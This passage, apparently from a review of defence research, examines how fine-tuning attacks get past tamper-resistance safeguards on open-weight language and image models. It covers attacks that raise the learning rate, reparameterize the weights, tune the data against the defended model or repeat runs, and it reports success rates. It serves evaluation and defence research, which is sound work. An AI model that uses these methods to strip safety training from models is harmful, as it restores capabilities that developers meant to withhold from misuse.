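Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had raised doubts about these tests earlier, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the attacks that the RepNoise and TAR papers had reported as unsuccessful. The same team discovered that TAR's resistance depended on the order of the attacker's examples.

A re-evaluation of RepNoise used the model its developers had released, with the same code, data and training settings. It shuffled the attack data but made no other changes, and ran each attack five times with different seeds. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, so the original result was reproducible. But at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one given the same training.

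An average over several runs would hide this. If each run has a one-in-five chance of breaking a defence, most runs will fail and the average will look reassuring, but an attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with unlimited training steps can also restart as often as they like, so testing a single very long run doesn't cover everything they could do.

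Qi and colleagues found that the verdict could also change with slight differences in how two programs implemented the same fine-tuning settings, or with a small change to the template used to put test questions to the model. Changing the template doesn't alter the weights, so a low score under one template may mean that the model responds poorly to that wording, not that the attack failed to restore the knowledge.

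They recommend making narrower claims. They compare a durable safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A defence could carry a similar label listing the attacks it withstood, the number of steps and the range of settings. TAR's original claim of resistance to 5,000 steps resembled such a label, but it did not account for chance.

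Qi and colleagues also distinguish the worst case, in which a determined attacker tries to remove the safeguards, from the average case, in which an ordinary user weakens them by accident. Someone adapting a model to office paperwork has no reason to search for the learning rate that defeats a defence, so resistance that holds only under common settings could still prevent accidents, even though it offers little security against an attacker.

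### Attackers who depart from the defender's plan

The sweep varied the learning rate and kept the data fixed. Li and colleagues varied several parts of the attack, one at a time, to find out how much each defence depends on guessing the attacker's choices. They tested four obstruction methods, including CLAMP and condition-number immunization from the previous section. The other two are IMMA, which adjusts an image generator so that a simulated fine-tuning attack works poorly, and MIMA, which extends IMMA to several concepts at once.

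In the main experiments, the harmful task was to imitate an artist's style with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The defender first erased the style from the model and then immunized it. The attacker fine-tuned the immunized model on 20 images in that style.

The study measures protection with the similarity gap ratio, which compares two models after the same attack:

similarity gap ratio = 100 × (U_original − U_immunized) / U_original

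U is how well the attacked model performs the harmful task, and "original" means the model without immunization. For images, U is the similarity between the attacked model's pictures and reference pictures in the artist's style. If the original scores 0.80 and the immunized model scores 0.60, the ratio is 25. A ratio of zero means immunization gave no protection, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the style better than the original did.

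The ratio is based on image similarity, not the percentage of attacks blocked. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so a ratio near 100 is practically impossible for images. The ratio also depends on how similarity is measured. For IMMA and the painter Thomas Kinkade, three standard measures gave ratios of about 8, 19 and 28 for the same attack. The researchers average the three, so changes in the ratio are more informative than its absolute size.

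The table shows the ratio averaged over five artists. In each row, the attacker changed only the part of the attack listed.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Random noise added to the images | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Source of the images | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Images tuned against the immunized model | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Function-preserving reparameterization | 8.1 | 9.6 |
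| Higher learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |

Raising the learning rate is the most damaging change and one of the easiest to make. It cut IMMA's ratio for Kinkade from 18.4 to 0.8. It also cut MIMA's average over four groups of artists from 20.8 to −5.3, with a negative ratio in every group. CLAMP still had a ratio of 23.8 for the illustrator Kelly McKernan but lost most of its protection for the other four artists.

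The ratio fell because the attacker was getting better imitations from the immunized models, not because the higher learning rate had damaged the original model. Li and colleagues found that the original's similarity scores barely moved, while those of the models defended with IMMA and CLAMP rose for every artist.

Reparameterizing the weights removed more than half of IMMA's average protection and about two-thirds of CLAMP's, even though every output of the released model stayed the same and the attacker used the same data, learning rate and number of steps as before. As with RepNoise in the relearning sweep, the protection came largely from how the model responded to the attacker's training rather than from missing information.

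These experiments don't show how removal would have performed. The attacker's 20 images contain the style, so even a model that had never seen the artist could learn a good deal from them. Immunizing a model against imitation therefore depends on obstruction, just as protecting a refusal does.

The researchers also tested CLAMP on three small language models. After fine-tuning on ordinary harmful examples, the defended models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of new requests. When the attacker first tuned the training requests against the immunized model, the rate rose to between 60% and 82%. Random changes of the same size to the requests had a much smaller effect.

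A high ratio can suggest very strong protection even when the attack barely works on the original model. For one of the models, the ratio under the ordinary attack was 79.6, and 1.2% of the immunized model's answers were harmful. Those figures imply a rate of only about 6% for the original. Under the stronger attack, 59.8% of the immunized model's answers were harmful, compared with 57.8% of the original's.

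CLAMP's developers designed it to keep working over thousands of steps, and none of these results shows that it fails to do so under the training procedure they had in mind. But the results show that increasing the number of steps a defense can withstand may be the wrong goal, because an attacker whose first procedure stalls can switch to another, and a guarantee against the first is little evidence of protection against the second.

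### Attempts to adapt the defences

A developer who knows about these weaknesses could try to include attacks that exploit them in the simulated attack. TAR's developers had some success when they added a new kind of attack to its training. Li and colleagues tried the same approach with two of the changes that had weakened the image defences.

Immunizing the model with five different captions per artist instead of one did little to prepare IMMA for new captions. The average ratio under the caption attack was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary version. An analysis of the weights suggests that the defence was tied mainly to the artist's name, which all five captions contained. Immunization had amplified the model's response to the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, but its response to other artists' names by only 11 to 15. A more varied set of captions might have worked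 better, though the attacker would still choose theirs after release.

They also immunized models against a moderately higher learning rate and then attacked them at exactly that rate, which should have been the ideal case for the defender. The average ratio was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 6.8 and 20.6 for the ordinary versions, which had not been prepared for that rate. Preparing for the attack did not restore the protection, though the results vary too much between runs to conclude that it made the defences worse.

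This failure is more worrying than the caption result because it suggests that larger steps are harder to obstruct in general, at least for these two methods. If the defences had only overfitted to one learning rate, adapting them to the right one should have helped. However, the researchers tried only simple adaptations and leave more advanced ones to future work.

A defender can also guess wrong about the data. For condition-number immunization, Li and colleagues considered a developer who knows the names of the categories to protect but doesn't have the attacker's photographs. They immunized an image classifier with synthetic pictures and let the attacker train on real ones. The ratio fell from 21.0 to 6.7 for a set of car models, from 35.6 to 6.5 for a second set of vehicles, and from 5.6 to −5.0 for flowers. Developers who test a defence on the images they used to build it will miss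 this loss.

### Slower learning over a whole run

A single score may not show whether a defence prevents learning or only delays it. In the flower experiment, the attacker trained a classifier for 50 epochs, and the researchers recorded its accuracy every ten epochs. Average accuracy over the five readings was 71.2% for the model immunized with real images and 75.2% for the original. The ratio of 5.6 is the average of the ratios at those readings. But by epoch 50 the immunized model had caught up, scoring 78.7% to the original's 78.1%, so all of its apparent protection came from the earlier readings.

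The theory predicts this kind of delay for any finite condition number. The delay was shorter when the attacker switched the optimizer to Adam. The ratio dropped from 5.6 to 0.9 for flowers and from 35.6 to 10.1 for the second set of vehicles.

For the car models, the immunized classifier was still behind at epoch 50, with 28.1% accuracy against 33.0%. The gap could be a longer version of the same delay, or immunization could have destroyed some of the detail that the attacker's classifier needs. Zheng and colleagues proved their results for linear models, in which the detail always survives and the gap must eventually close. A real image classifier isn't linear, so the attacker would have to train for longer to find out which explanation is right.

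The relearning sweep has the same problem in reverse, because Rosati and colleagues stopped each run as soon as its accuracy passed 60%. This is enough to show that an attack succeeded, since the attacker can keep the model from that point, but it doesn't show where the accuracy would have levelled off. If a filtered model levels off well below an unfiltered one after the same training, it has probably learned all the facts the attack data contains, but if both reach the same accuracy, the filter has only slowed the attacker.
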